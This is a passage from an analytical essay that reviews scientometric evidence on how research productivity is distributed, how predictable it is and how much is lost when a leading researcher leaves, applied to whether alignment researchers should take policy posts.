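Shared authorship can greatly change who appears to be productive. Martin and colleagues listed the fifty people with the most papers in the *Physical Review*, then removed the papers with fifty or more authors. Only one of the fifty was still on the list. The removed papers were 0.7% of the total, but big collaborations publish a lot and every member gets credit for each paper. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (Mingers and Leydesdorff, 2015) gives the example of a paper on the discovery of the Higgs boson, which has 2,932 authors.

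Dividing the credit equally removes most of this distortion, but it assumes that every author contributed equally. If a group leader and three students write a paper, each gets a quarter of the credit, whether the leader had the idea and designed the experiment or only commented on the draft. To estimate the research lost if she moved into policy, we need to know how much of the work would have happened without her, and no rule for dividing credit can establish that. Lotka's rule, which gave the senior author all the credit, would overstate the loss if her students could carry on without her.

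Team size also affects comparisons over time. The average *Physical Review* paper had a little over one author a century ago and has about four now, excluding the largest collaborations. A modern physicist can therefore have a longer list of papers than a predecessor without having done more work. The number of authors in these journals has grown slightly faster than the number of papers, so output per physicist has stayed flat or fallen slightly.

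Another problem with citations is that success attracts more success. Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Advantage*, argue that this process explains why output is so unequal in many occupations. A researcher who publishes well early on finds it easier to attract productive collaborators, and editors may be more receptive to her next paper, so her output grows even if her ability doesn't.

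They tested the idea on 229 datasets with about 634,000 observations, from fields including research, entertainment, politics, sport, sales and manufacturing. Heavier tails were more common where past output made further output easier, where a few people could take most of the rewards and where workers had more autonomy. Complex jobs were also more likely to produce a power law. A low ceiling on how much anyone could produce made heavy tails less common. Scientists have a lot of autonomy and no obvious ceiling on their output, so we would expect it to be heavy-tailed.

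Beck and colleagues had earlier argued that job performance, defined by how people behave at work, follows a bell curve. Aguinis and colleagues counted results instead, and Beck and colleagues accepted that such counts were very far from a bell curve. Both findings can be true if modest differences in how well people work lead to large differences in what they achieve.

A publication record doesn't show how much of a researcher's output comes from her position rather than her own skill, which matters when deciding whether she should move into policy. Suppose a group leader produces ten times the average partly because she has the best students, the most computing power and priority access to collaborators. If she leaves for government, much of that advantage may pass to someone else, so the field would lose less than her record suggests. It would lose nearly all of her output if that output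 came from skill nobody else has.

Even the raw number of citations depends on the database. Mingers and Leydesdorff compared two databases' counts for one of the two of them. Web of Science, which covers selected journals, had 3,796 citations to his work, while Google Scholar, which searches the web, had 13,063. The gap varies, so the choice of database can change how researchers rank. They also describe a study of 4,600 publications from three British business schools. Google Scholar had 3,023 of these and Web of Science had only 1,004, none of them conference papers or working papers. Google Scholar has faults too, including duplicate entries and citations from documents that aren't research.

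### Inferring productivity from what scientists would pay

Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, tried to avoid counting papers. They used a survey in which 4,003 professors at about 150 major US research institutions gave the lowest salary at which they would accept each of four hypothetical offers from their employers. Three offers came with a lower salary. Two of these gave the professors more guaranteed research funding over five years, either $250,000 or $1 million, and the third removed all their administrative duties. The fourth offer added 20 hours of these duties a month for a higher salary.

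The idea is that someone who can turn an extra dollar or hour into a lot of knowledge should be willing to give up more salary to get it. Bertolotti and colleagues assume that a researcher's output is

Y = α × B^γ × R^(1−γ)

where B is funding, R is research time and γ is how much the work depends on money as opposed to time. The remaining term, α, is productivity, meaning how much knowledge a person gets out of a given amount of money and time. They estimated α for each professor from the answers, after allowing for differences in how much people value salary and free time. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding.

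Within broad fields, the estimated α at the 90th percentile was about 52 times the 10th-percentile value. Comparing people in narrower fields and controlling for other differences reduced the ratio to about 29. If α were log-normal, these ratios would imply a σ of about 1.5 and 1.3, and the top 1% would have 22% and 16% of the total, respectively. That is two or three times the share of career citations in Daniel and Todd's table. Much of the difference probably arises because the survey covered a broader range of people. The professors' citations, adjusted for field, had a 90th-to-10th percentile ratio of 56, while the curve for long-career physicists implies a ratio of about 9.

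The true spread of productivity is probably smaller. The estimates measure what professors believe about themselves, so if some are overconfident and others modest, α will vary more than ability does. The offers were hypothetical, and only 3.3% of recipients completed the survey, although their publication and grant records were similar to those of non-respondents. Bertolotti and colleagues also can't separate ability from advantages built up over a career, and they treat their result as a plausible upper bound.

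They then calculated that total output would rise by around 160% if someone who knew every α reassigned funding and duties within each field to maximise it. In an earlier draft, they explain that the best arrangement made administrative duties much more unequal, so that the most productive people could spend more time on research. This is close to the argument for sending less productive researchers into policy posts, and it has the same weakness. In practice nobody knows every α, and Bertolotti and colleagues found it difficult to predict who had too much or too little.

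The survey also suggests that paper counts miss some kinds of output. Professors with higher estimates of α tended to have more publications and citations, which supports both measures. But those who concentrated on journal articles for other academics were less likely to write books or develop products for people outside academia. In their earlier draft, Bertolotti and colleagues warn that publication measures can therefore correlate negatively with other measures of output. Ranking researchers by number of papers would put someone who builds widely used software below a colleague who writes many minor articles.

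### AI and alignment

Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina (2019), in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications of Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI papers in Web of Science from 2008 to 2017. Of 23,460 authors, 81% had one paper, 12% had two and 4% had three. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that Lotka's inverse-square law holds, but their own test rejects it, because the law predicts that only 61% of authors will have one paper. The number of authors with x papers fell in proportion to about 1/x^2.84, much faster than the 1/x^2 that the law predicts.

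Based on Ahmad and colleagues' counts, the top 1% of authors wrote about 6% of the total and the top 10% about 26%. The true shares may be somewhat higher, since the counts stop at ten papers. A more serious problem is that they searched for the phrase "artificial intelligence", so a leading researcher could publish thirty papers on neural networks in those years and appear in the data once or not at all. The study is therefore weak evidence about how unequal AI researchers' output is, and it ends before most of today's alignment research began.

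None of these studies measured alignment researchers, and most of the problems above would apply to one that did. Much alignment research comes from companies and non-profits, and some of it appears as blog posts, technical reports or software that a database such as Web of Science would miss. The field is young, so few people have the twenty-year records that Sinatra and colleagues required.

For now, any estimate of how concentrated alignment research output is has to come from other fields, and the choice of field can decide who should take a policy post. In the theory section's example of an important post, the group leader would achieve 30 units a year and the newcomer 20, a policy gap of 10. Suppose the group leader is in the top 1% of researchers and the newcomer's research is worth the field's average of 1 unit. If alignment output is as concentrated as the paper counts for long-career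 physicists, her research is worth 4 units, the research gap is 3 and she should clearly go. With the career citation figures, her research is worth about 7 units and she should still go. If the professors' beliefs about their own productivity are a better guide, her research is worth 16 to 22 units, so the research gap is at least 15 and the newcomer should go.

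## Whether top researchers can be recognised early: career tracking

A newcomer choosing between research and policy has almost no publication record, so the expected loss to research from moving them into policy depends on how well anyone can forecast their work.

Suppose 100 people enter alignment research this year and five of them would become top researchers, producing 10 units a year instead of 1, as in the theory section's example. If nobody can tell them apart, sending any 20 of them into policy loses an expected 20 × 1.45 = 29 units a year. But suppose their supervisors can pick out 20 promising newcomers, including four of the five future top researchers. Each of the promising 20 then has an expected output of 2.8 units a year, and each of the other 80 about 1.1. Sending 20 of the 80 loses about 22 units a year, while sending the promising 20 loses 56. Good forecasts therefore slightly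 reduce the expected research loss from moving most juniors and greatly increase it for the few who look promising.

### How far early output predicts later output

Kwiek and Szymula (2025), in *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes*, followed 320,564 scientists from the 38 OECD countries who were still publishing in 2023 and had started at least 25 years earlier. They split each career into an early stage (publishing years 5 to 14), a middle stage (years 15 to 24) and a late stage (measured by output from 2019 to 2023). At each stage, they ranked the scientists within 16 disciplines by papers per year and divided each ranking into ten equal classes. Papers in highly cited journals counted for more, and every coauthor got full credit.

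A researcher's early class was a good predictor of their chance of being in the top class by mid-career. If early and later output were unrelated, every figure here would be 10%.

| Class in early career | Chance of being in the top 10% by mid-career |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 52% |
| Next 10% | 21% |
| Third 10% | 10% |
| Fourth 10% | 6% |
| Middle three classes below that (average) | 2.6% |
| Bottom three classes (average) | 0.7% |

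Between mid-career and late career, 54% of the top class stayed in it. The bottom class was less stable, with 37% staying in it from early to mid-career and 31% from mid-career to late career. Moves between the bottom and top classes were rare. Of the 32,063 scientists in the bottom class early in their careers, 162 had reached the top by mid-career, while 82 scientists fell from top to bottom over the same period. Between mid-career and late career, 436 rose from bottom to top and 222 fell from top to bottom.

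Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers ‘almost never happens’* (2026) reported these results under a headline that overstates them. Scientists almost never climb from the bottom tenth to the top tenth, but 48% of the mid-career top class had not been in the top class earlier. Most of them came from just below it. A field that kept only its early top 10% would lose nearly half of its future top performers. If it kept the top 30%, it would keep 84% of them, and each person it released would have had only a 2.3% chance of reaching the top class.

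The figures can also be used to estimate how much to discount an impressive early record. If output is log-normal with a σ of 1, researchers in the top tenth produce 3.9 times the average. If those who drop out of the top class also land in the lower classes in the same proportions as others rose from them, an early top-class researcher can be expected to produce about 2.6 times the average at the next stage. Moving her into policy would still lose much more research than moving an average colleague, but about a third less than her record suggests.

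Computer science is probably the closest of the 16 disciplines to alignment, and early records predicted mid-career success less well there than in any of the others. Only 48% of its early top class stayed at the top, and 21% of its mid-career top performers came from outside the early top 30%, compared with 16% across all disciplines.

### What persistence leaves open

Everyone in the study stayed in science for at least 25 years. In earlier work, Kwiek and Szymula found that about a third of scientists stop publishing within five years of their first paper and about half within ten. The 52% chance therefore applies only to people who stay in science. The chance is lower for a promising student who might leave for a software company.

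The study also can't show why the same people stay among the most productive. Kwiek and Szymula suggest that lasting differences in ability and the cumulative advantage described in the previous section may both contribute.

Another limitation is that the classes rank people mainly by how much they publish. Weighting papers by journal gives a dull paper in a famous journal more credit than an important one in an obscure journal. The top class is also fairly broad. Among late-career computer scientists, it starts at about three times the median output, so a researcher can belong to it while producing far less than the ten-to-one producers in the earlier examples. The study gives no direct evidence on whether anyone can identify the future top 1%.

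Finally, the forecast comes too late for many of these decisions. The early stage starts in the fifth year of publishing, by which time a junior fellowship in Washington would already be over. Someone who published his first paper last year isn't in any of the classes yet.

### Luck, ability and the length of a record

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, looked instead at the value of papers, measured by citations in the ten years after publication. They found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of her papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Under this "random-impact rule", a researcher who has written five of the 50 papers she will ever write has a 10% chance of having already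 written her most cited one.

Random timing doesn't mean that everyone is equally good. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which all scientists draw their papers from the same distribution, so that the only difference between them is how many they write. It failed, because very highly cited papers came from people whose other papers were also well cited. They then turned to the model mentioned in the previous section:

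impact of a paper = Q × p

where p is luck and Q is the scientist's own factor, which stays the same throughout her career. When they fitted the model to their data on physicists, the variance of log p was 0.93 and the variance of log Q was 0.21. Luck therefore accounts for 0.93/(0.93 + 0.21), or about 82%, of the variation in the log impact of individual papers.

From these two numbers we can work out how long a record has to be before it says much about its author. Averaging over n papers divides the variance due to luck by n, so the fraction of the differences between people's averages that reflects Q is

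0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n).

This is 18% for one paper, 53% for five, 69% for ten and 82% for twenty. If the newcomer's only paper is in the top 1% by impact, the best guess is that his Q is about 1.6 times a typical scientist's, which puts him around the 84th percentile. If he had ten papers and their average was in the top 1% of such averages, the best guess would be 2.4 times, or about the 97th percentile.

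Even that is optimistic, since the calculation uses ten years of citations for each paper. An experienced supervisor may recognise a good paper much sooner, and can also see how the student works. But the calculation is still a reason not to infer too much from one brilliant result.

A stable Q may reflect reputation as well as ability, since scientists may be more likely to cite authors they have heard of.

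### Tests taken before a research career

Both of these studies mostly start with people who stayed in science and look backwards. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, instead traced all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers between 1981 and 2000, including those who never became mathematicians. Contestants solve six problems for a maximum of 42 points.

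Higher scorers were more likely to earn a PhD in mathematics, published more, and received more citations. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as PhD graduates of top-ten mathematics programmes. So a test lasting a few hours can partly predict research success, even among people who are all extremely good at mathematics.

But most contestants did not become mathematicians. About 22% earned a maths PhD, and 0.2%, or around nine people, won a Fields Medal. Roughly 380 of the contestants had won Olympiad gold, so even if all nine Fields medallists were among them, a gold medallist's chance of winning a Fields Medal was at most about 2.5%. Olympiad contestants include far more than their share of future top mathematicians, but Olympiad results aren't enough to predict which contestants those will be.

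The medal itself seems to have made little difference to later careers. Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants just above and just below the medal thresholds, who had nearly the same scores but different prizes. The mathematics blogger vEnhance reports that they found no additional effect from a better medal. This is some evidence against the idea that early success predicts later success only because it attracts rewards. Circumstances also matter a lot. Contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score.

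An Olympiad for alignment researchers would probably predict research success less well than the mathematical Olympiad does for mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaule point out that contest problems are known to have solutions, while research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses. Much of the difficulty in alignment is deciding which questions are worth asking, and a timed exam would hardly test that.

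### What happens after tenure

The evidence so far has been about rank, not whether researchers produce more or less valuable work as they become senior. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied this second question in *Tenure and research trajectories*. They tracked 12,611 people who got tenure (a permanent job as a professor) at US universities between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after.

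Publication rates rose steeply before tenure and usually peaked the year before it. The timing was the same whether people got tenure 6 or 14 years after their PhD, which suggests that the approaching decision mattered more than their age. Afterwards, output stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Tripodi told Physics World, in *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, that teams and steady funding may keep laboratories productive. In alignment, a researcher who runs a team of engineers and a large computing budget is more like a laboratory head, while one who works alone on theory is more like a mathematician.

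Impact declined after tenure in all 15 disciplines. Both the number and the share of papers in the top 5% by citations fell, while the share that combined earlier work in unusual ways rose. Professors' most cited papers also tended to come before tenure, which contradicts the random-impact rule. Tripodi and colleagues found that the rule did hold for comparable researchers who were not on the tenure track. This suggests that strong incentives can lead researchers to produce their best work earlier, although the comparison was not an experiment.

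That makes records from just before tenure hard to use. Differences in publication rates between professors shrank as tenure approached, were smallest the year before tenure, and then widened again. Someone ranking junior professors at that point would be comparing them when they looked most alike and when many were at a temporary peak.

Hot streaks, in which a researcher's best work clusters in a few years, would cause a similar problem. A young researcher who has produced 10 units a year for three years may be about to fall back to 2, and sending her into government would then lose only 2 units a year. Liu and colleagues (2018) studied such streaks in scientific and artistic careers. Tripodi and colleagues cite that study and Sinatra and colleagues for the finding that people's best work comes at random points in their careers. If so, we can infer little from a researcher's age about whether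 her best years are over.

### Are younger scientists more original?

In May 2026, Cui, Lin, Wu and Evans published a study in *Science* of 12.5 million scientists with at least three papers each. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports their finding that younger scientists more often replace established ideas, while older ones become better at combining ideas that nobody had connected. The average age of the work scientists cited also rose by about a month with each year of their careers. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of 40 years or more, the chance of writing one of the 10% most disruptive papers fell sharply with career age in every field.

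Everything here depends on what "disruptive" means. The study used an index based on three groups of later papers: those that cite only the paper in question (i), those that cite both it and its references (j), and those that cite only its references (k). The index is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

The disruption index (D) is based on the idea that when a paper overturns earlier work, people stop citing that work. But Larrègue and Gingras (2026) note in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that three citations are enough for a high score. If two later papers cite only the paper and one also cites its references, D is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, although nobody would call the paper a breakthrough.

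They also reanalysed the study's data by country. Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the largest shares of disruptive papers. China had 26.9%, although its researchers had almost the same average career age. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect local citation habits, such as replacing international references with national ones.

A similar effect might explain part of the result for young scientists. Baten (2025) found that beginners' disruptive papers draw on less canonical work. Later authors are less likely to cite obscure references, so such papers could score higher even if their ideas were no more original. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) argues that the index may mostly measure how far a paper generalises earlier work. However, the paper's alternative measures also fell with academic age, though less strongly, so the decline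 is probably not just an artefact of one formula.

Citations also give some support to a decline. Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* (2022) reports that, on one measure, the impact of biomedical scientists' work falls by between a half and two-thirds over their careers. In the physicists' data, a scientist at the 93rd percentile for Q has about twice the typical Q, so halving the impact of her papers would bring her down to the typical level. She may make up for it by writing more, since Sinatra and colleagues found that the yearly output of high-impact physicists almost tripled during their careers.

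Older research is more favourable to experience. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) cites work by Wray in which middle-aged rather than young scientists made a disproportionate share of significant discoveries. Overall, the evidence suggests that an experienced researcher's next paper may well have less impact than her early ones, but it doesn't establish that juniors as a group produce more valuable research.

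### Seniority as a guide to rank in a young field

Seniority is a surprisingly weak guide to productivity rank. The late-career computer scientists in Kwiek and Szymula's study had all been publishing for at least 25 years, yet the output needed to enter the top class was ten times the output needed to leave the bottom one. Rank may even matter more among senior researchers. *Academic vs. Biological Age in Research on Academic Careers* (2021) describes a study of Spanish scientists in which top and middling performers maintained or increased their output with age, while low performers declined. Moving the wrong senior researcher into policy could therefore lose more research than moving the wrong junior one, but senior researchers also have longer records by which to compare them.

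In alignment, that record is often short even for senior people. Someone who published her first paper in 2016 and now runs a team would still be in the early stage by Kwiek and Szymula's definition. Few alignment papers are old enough to have ten years of citations.

Other senior people built their records in other fields. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found, across millions of papers and patents, that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work. A distinguished physicist who turned to alignment two years ago may therefore rank much lower in her new field than in her old one. The penalty may be smaller for people who change topics often, since *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) found that scientists who keep exploring new fields remain innovative while specialists decline. Tripodi and colleagues also found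 that when professors took up a new topic after tenure, their papers on it had more impact than their further papers on old topics.

It would be safer to judge the physicist mainly on her alignment work. If she has five papers in the field, the Q model implies that about half of the gap between her average and the field's is lasting, so our estimate for her should be about halfway between the two. The estimate for a newcomer with one paper should stay much closer to the field's average, unless his supervisors or a place in a selective AI safety fellowship provide further evidence.

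## What is lost when a leading researcher leaves: natural experiments

The loss from a researcher's departure can be smaller than her own output if colleagues replace some of her work. It can be larger if colleagues become less productive without her, or if people who would have joined the field to work with her go elsewhere.

Economists study the effect of losing a scientist through natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the research removes some scientists and not others. They can then compare the colleagues left behind with similar scientists who lost nobody. Simply comparing a field before and after someone leaves doesn't isolate the effect of the departure, because people may choose to leave when their field is already in decline.

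### Losses to collaborators

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists ("stars"), who were 57 on average. They identified 5,267 coauthors, about 47 per star, all established faculty members rather than students. They matched 96% of these coauthors to similar coauthors of stars who had not died, based on career age, publication history and record of working with the star.

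After a star's death, the coauthors' output, weighted towards papers in highly cited journals, fell by 8.2% relative to the matched group. Their output of papers written without the star fell by 5.3%, so the decline was not limited to joint projects. It became clear only after three or four years, and the coauthors' output never recovered. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that it takes time to use up a star's last ideas, and that the loss may not be felt until the next grant application. The published version (2010) gives the same overall range of 5 to 8%.

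The average hides large differences between coauthors. The figures below follow from the estimates in the working paper.

| Group of coauthors | Change in output after the star's death |
|---|---|
| All | −8% |
| The quarter whose topics were closest to the star's | −17% |
| The other three-quarters | −6% |
| Those whose star was in the most cited quarter of all stars | −11% |
| Those whose star was less cited | −3% (could be zero) |
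| Those who shared papers with the star only when both were in the middle of the author list | +1% (could be zero) |

The paper's text reports a 12.2% loss for the coauthors whose topics were closest, which seems to be in addition to the loss other coauthors suffered.

This pattern suggests that coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas. Azoulay and colleagues did not find larger losses when the star had sat on a funding panel, though we would expect them if coauthors had depended on the star for favours. Coauthors at the star's own institution did no worse than those elsewhere. People who had written ten or more papers with the star seem to have found new partners, since their work without the star rose by about 6%. That estimate is imprecise, however, and their total output still fell. Losing the star had a weaker effect on older coauthors, and the effect was indistinguishable from zero for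 those more than 25 years into their careers.

A 5% fall adds up across many coauthors. At the time of the death, the average coauthor had published 88 papers and the average star 140. If their output at the time was in the same ratio, the coauthors' loss of independent work added up to 47 × 0.053 × 88/140, or about 1.6 times the star's own output. That overstates the loss to science, because a paper by three of the coauthors counts three times and because other people may have done better after the death. But the estimate shows that a leading researcher's effect on her colleagues can matter as much as her own papers.

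The dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany allows a similar comparison in other fields. In April 1933, the government passed a law to remove Jewish and politically opposed academics from universities, and 13 to 18% of physicists, chemists and mathematicians lost their posts within two years. Losses ranged from nobody in some departments to more than half the researchers in others. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, tracked the scientists who stayed and found that losing department colleagues did not reduce their output, even when those colleagues were very distinguished.

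In a 2008 draft of *Peer Effects in Science*, however, Waldinger estimated that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The loss affected only those who had published with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years. In the life sciences, by contrast, recent and long-past coauthors were affected about equally. Both studies found that working near a leading scientist matters much less than collaborating with her.

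Students may be an exception. The abstract of another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of local faculty is very important for PhD students, who don't yet belong to a professional network outside their university. The star-death estimates exclude students who did not later become faculty, so they probably miss some of the loss when a group leader leaves. A group leader who moves to government while three of her students are midway through their doctorates may do more harm than one who waits until her students finish.

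### Who fills the gap

We can learn little about a whole field from coauthors' losses if other people take up the work. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, therefore looked at everyone who published in a star scientist's area. They studied 452 star life scientists who died while still active in research, about half of them after a long illness. They used the wording and keywords of papers to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these stars had worked, and compared these subfields with 31,142 others around similar papers by stars who were still alive. They left the stars' own papers out of the counts.

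After a star died, papers by former coauthors fell by 20.7% and papers by non-collaborators rose by 8.6%. The coauthors had been writing only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Papers by non-collaborators kept increasing, and after five years the increase made up for the coauthors' decline.

Most of the new work came from scientists in other areas who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but used newer ideas from elsewhere and mostly did not build on the star's papers. The increase was greatest among papers that later became very highly cited, while the number of little-cited papers fell slightly, if at all.

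These outsiders could apparently have contributed earlier, but stayed away while the star was alive. Few stars were in a position to keep them out, since only three of the 452 had sat on a federal funding panel in their last five years and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Outsiders mainly entered the subfields of the most eminent stars. They also seem to have been less likely to enter subfields where the star's coauthors controlled much of the funding or worked mostly with one another, though the evidence for this is weaker.

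These findings don't show that losing a star is harmless. The outsiders' total output did not rise, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. The subfields that gained most were those in which the star's work had been slowing. The counts also exclude the star's own papers, which are the most obvious part of the loss.

The effect on alignment depends partly on where the replacements come from. Suppose a leader in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, takes a government job. If the people who take up her questions had been working on image recognition, alignment gains researchers, but if they had been working on another alignment problem, effort has only moved within the field.

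### Losses to an institution

A department can suffer for decades after losing scientists, even if those who stay work as well as before. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the Nazi dismissals of scientists with the Allied bombing of German and Austrian universities during the Second World War. Night bombing was so inaccurate that chance largely determined which departments lost their buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its facilities. Only the dismissals had a lasting effect.

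The dismissed scientists made up 15% of physicists but had received 64% of the citations to physics papers published before 1933, according to a blog post on the study, also called *Bombs, Brains, and Science*. Losing one scientist in the top 5% reduced a department's output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations in the long run.

Waldinger also estimated that between 1933 and 1980 the affected departments published 9,576 fewer papers in top journals than they otherwise would have, a fall of about a third. That is about eight times the 1,181 such papers that the dismissed scientists published in those years. The main reason seems to be that departments without their best scientists could no longer attract good young ones.

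The loss to science as a whole was much smaller than the loss to German departments. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, and promising students who might once have gone to Göttingen went to Princeton instead. If an AI company's alignment team loses its leader and good applicants join another company's alignment team instead, the field may lose very little. It loses more if those applicants work on making AI more capable.

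One reader of the blog post asked whether the dismissals did so much damage because they were a deliberate policy, which could have put people off joining German universities. That may have made every department less attractive, but it would not explain the difference Waldinger found between departments that lost many scientists and those that lost few, since all were under the same regime. A department that had expelled its best people may still have had a worse reputation than its neighbours, which would not happen to a group whose leader left for a public post.

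More recent evidence comes from scientists who change jobs. In *Where Discovery Happens*, Chandra and Xu (2025) tracked over 180,000 scientists who had published in leading life-science journals, of whom more than 19,000 had moved between institutions. They compared the change in each mover's output with the difference in average output between the two institutions. A scientist who moved to an institution with 20% higher average output would produce 20% more if output depended entirely on the institution, and the same amount as before if it depended entirely on the individual.

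Chandra and Xu attribute 50 to 60% of the differences in output between places to the institutions themselves, and the rest to the people who work there. If a scientist moves to an equally productive institution, we should therefore expect no change in her output. Their abstract describes the figure as 50 to 60% of a scientist's output, which is easy to misread as meaning that a scientist who leaves a university takes only half of her output with her.

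About two-thirds of the institutional effect comes from the presence of star researchers, those in the top 5% of their institution, so stars would account for 33 to 40% of the differences between places. Chandra and Xu also found some evidence that the coauthors a star leaves behind produce less afterward. This seems to conflict with Waldinger's finding that distinguished colleagues in the same department made no difference.

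Part of the explanation may be that stars tend to work in places with other advantages. Chandra and Xu found that more productive institutions also spend more on research, win more grants and have more large instruments, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit would disappear if the stars left. Modern laboratory biology may also depend more on shared equipment and staff than physics and mathematics did in the 1930s. Researchers may also benefit most from colleagues who closely resemble them. Bosquet, Combes and co-authors used a French national contest that determined where academics worked, and found benefits from colleagues within narrow groups defined by specialism, age and gender, even among people who had never written a paper together. But this doesn't settle the disagreement, because Waldinger's draft reports no effect from colleagues in the same specialism.

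The job-change results are also relevant to a researcher who joins a government testing institute and continues to publish. Suppose the average researcher at the institute produces half as much as the average researcher in her old group. If the life-science estimates apply, her output would fall by roughly 25 to 30%, even if she spent the same hours on research. The fall would be smaller if the institute had several strong researchers in her area, and larger if official duties took up much of her week.

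### Temporary moves and changes of topic

Many researchers who take a policy post intend to return, so their departure is quite different from a death or an expulsion. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic research, offers a closer comparison. It borrows academics from universities to work as programme officers, who oversee the review of grant proposals. These "rotators" then go back to their departments. Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein (2019) found that after a rotator returned, the rotator's colleagues won more research funding than similar academics who had no rotator in their department. A likely reason is that the rotators had learned how the agency judges proposals and told their colleagues.

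An alignment researcher could bring back something similar from government. After two years of reviewing companies' safety cases, she would know which results officials can use and which they ignore, and her colleagues could choose their projects accordingly. But grants are a poor measure of this benefit. If the agency's budget is fixed, extra money for a rotator's colleagues means less for someone else, and total research may not increase. The gain in funding also doesn't measure how much of her own research a rotator gives up. Rotators read proposals in their own field, so they probably find it easier to return to research than someone who has spent two years drafting bills.

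Hill and colleagues found that the pivot penalty described in the previous section, a steep drop in impact as researchers move away from their earlier work, has grown over the past five decades. It applies at every career stage and to productive and unproductive researchers alike, so a star should expect it too. It also appears when events push people into a new topic, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. Researchers who make large moves also have more trouble getting published.

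Hill and colleagues measured moves from one research topic to another, so moving into policy is not a pivot in their sense. Someone who returns from Congress to the problem she left may suffer no penalty if it is still unsolved and still matters. The penalty becomes relevant if the field has moved on and she has to work on something new. It may also apply to a theorist who joins AISI and starts running experiments on AI models. The pivot penalty makes it plausible that a returning researcher would be less productive for a while, but we can't infer from it whether the theory section's figure of 80% is about right.

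The pivot penalty also applies to the people who might replace her, which suggests that outsiders would be poor substitutes for a leading specialist. Yet outsiders who entered a star researcher's subfield after the star died wrote an unusual number of highly cited papers. Both findings can be true because those outsiders chose to enter, and may have done so only when they had a promising idea. A funder who needs to replace a departed group leader by next year, and recruits whoever is willing to switch, should probably expect results closer to those the pivot penalty predicts.

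### Carrying the results over to alignment

A scientist in government can still talk to her former colleagues. Most of the scientists dismissed in Germany emigrated, and joint research between them and those who stayed almost ceased, according to *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (Onozuka, 2012), a Japanese review of Waldinger's work. An alignment researcher at CAISI, by contrast, could read drafts, suggest experiments and advise students. If collaborators mainly lose a source of ideas when a star scientist dies, a few hours of conversation a month might prevent much of the loss. Conflict-of-interest rules could limit this, since an official who tests a company's models may not be free to advise its alignment team.

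For the same reason, her departure may bring in fewer outsiders, and so fewer new ideas, than a death would. Outsiders seem to have stayed away from stars' subfields because they didn't want to challenge the leading figure. A researcher who leaves to head a testing institute may become even more prominent, and may come back in two years.

The size of the field also matters, but it could make the loss from a departure larger or smaller. Academic medicine in the United States employs more than 200,000 faculty, so almost any subfield has many researchers nearby who could move into it. Alignment has far fewer specialists. If only four people understand a particular method and one of them leaves, the other three may not have time to take over her projects. However, many people in the much larger field of machine learning have the technical skills to contribute. Whether they would move into alignment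 depends on funding and on their interest in the problem, and a departure does not increase that interest.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. They expect insiders to take over more often where research needs expensive equipment, because the people who control the equipment can choose a successor. Outsiders may find it easier to enter fields where scientists work alone or in very small groups. They leave open what would happen in industrial research. Alignment includes all three kinds of research. A team leader at an AI company has access to unreleased models and a great deal of computing power, and her successor will probably be someone the company already employs. But anyone with the right training can take up a problem that a theorist has published.

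They also point out that a dominant figure can help a new field, because shared assumptions and methods help people build on each other's work. Alignment is young enough for this to matter. If a leader leaves before her field has agreed on how to measure progress, newcomers may start many separate projects that nobody can compare.

Even a small effect on collaborators can change who should take the policy post. In the theory section's example of an important post, the group leader would achieve 10 units a year more than the newcomer, but choosing her over the newcomer would lose 9 units of research. If she has 15 collaborators who each produce 3 units a year, and her departure reduces their output by 5%, another 2.25 units are lost. The total research loss is then 11.25 units, so the newcomer should go. If regular contact prevented half of the collaborators' loss, the total would fall to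 about 10.1 and the two options would be almost equal. If researchers from outside alignment also made up 2 units of her work, she should go.

The star-death results are more useful for deciding which senior researcher should move. The scientists in that study were all eminent, but the loss to coauthors was clear only when the scientist who died was among the most cited quarter of them. A senior researcher of ordinary productivity is therefore unlikely to harm her collaborators' work much by leaving. In the example with three candidates, sending the typical senior researcher was better than sending the top one by 5 units a year. If only the top researcher's departure harms her collaborators, and they lose 2.25 units, the difference grows to 7.25.

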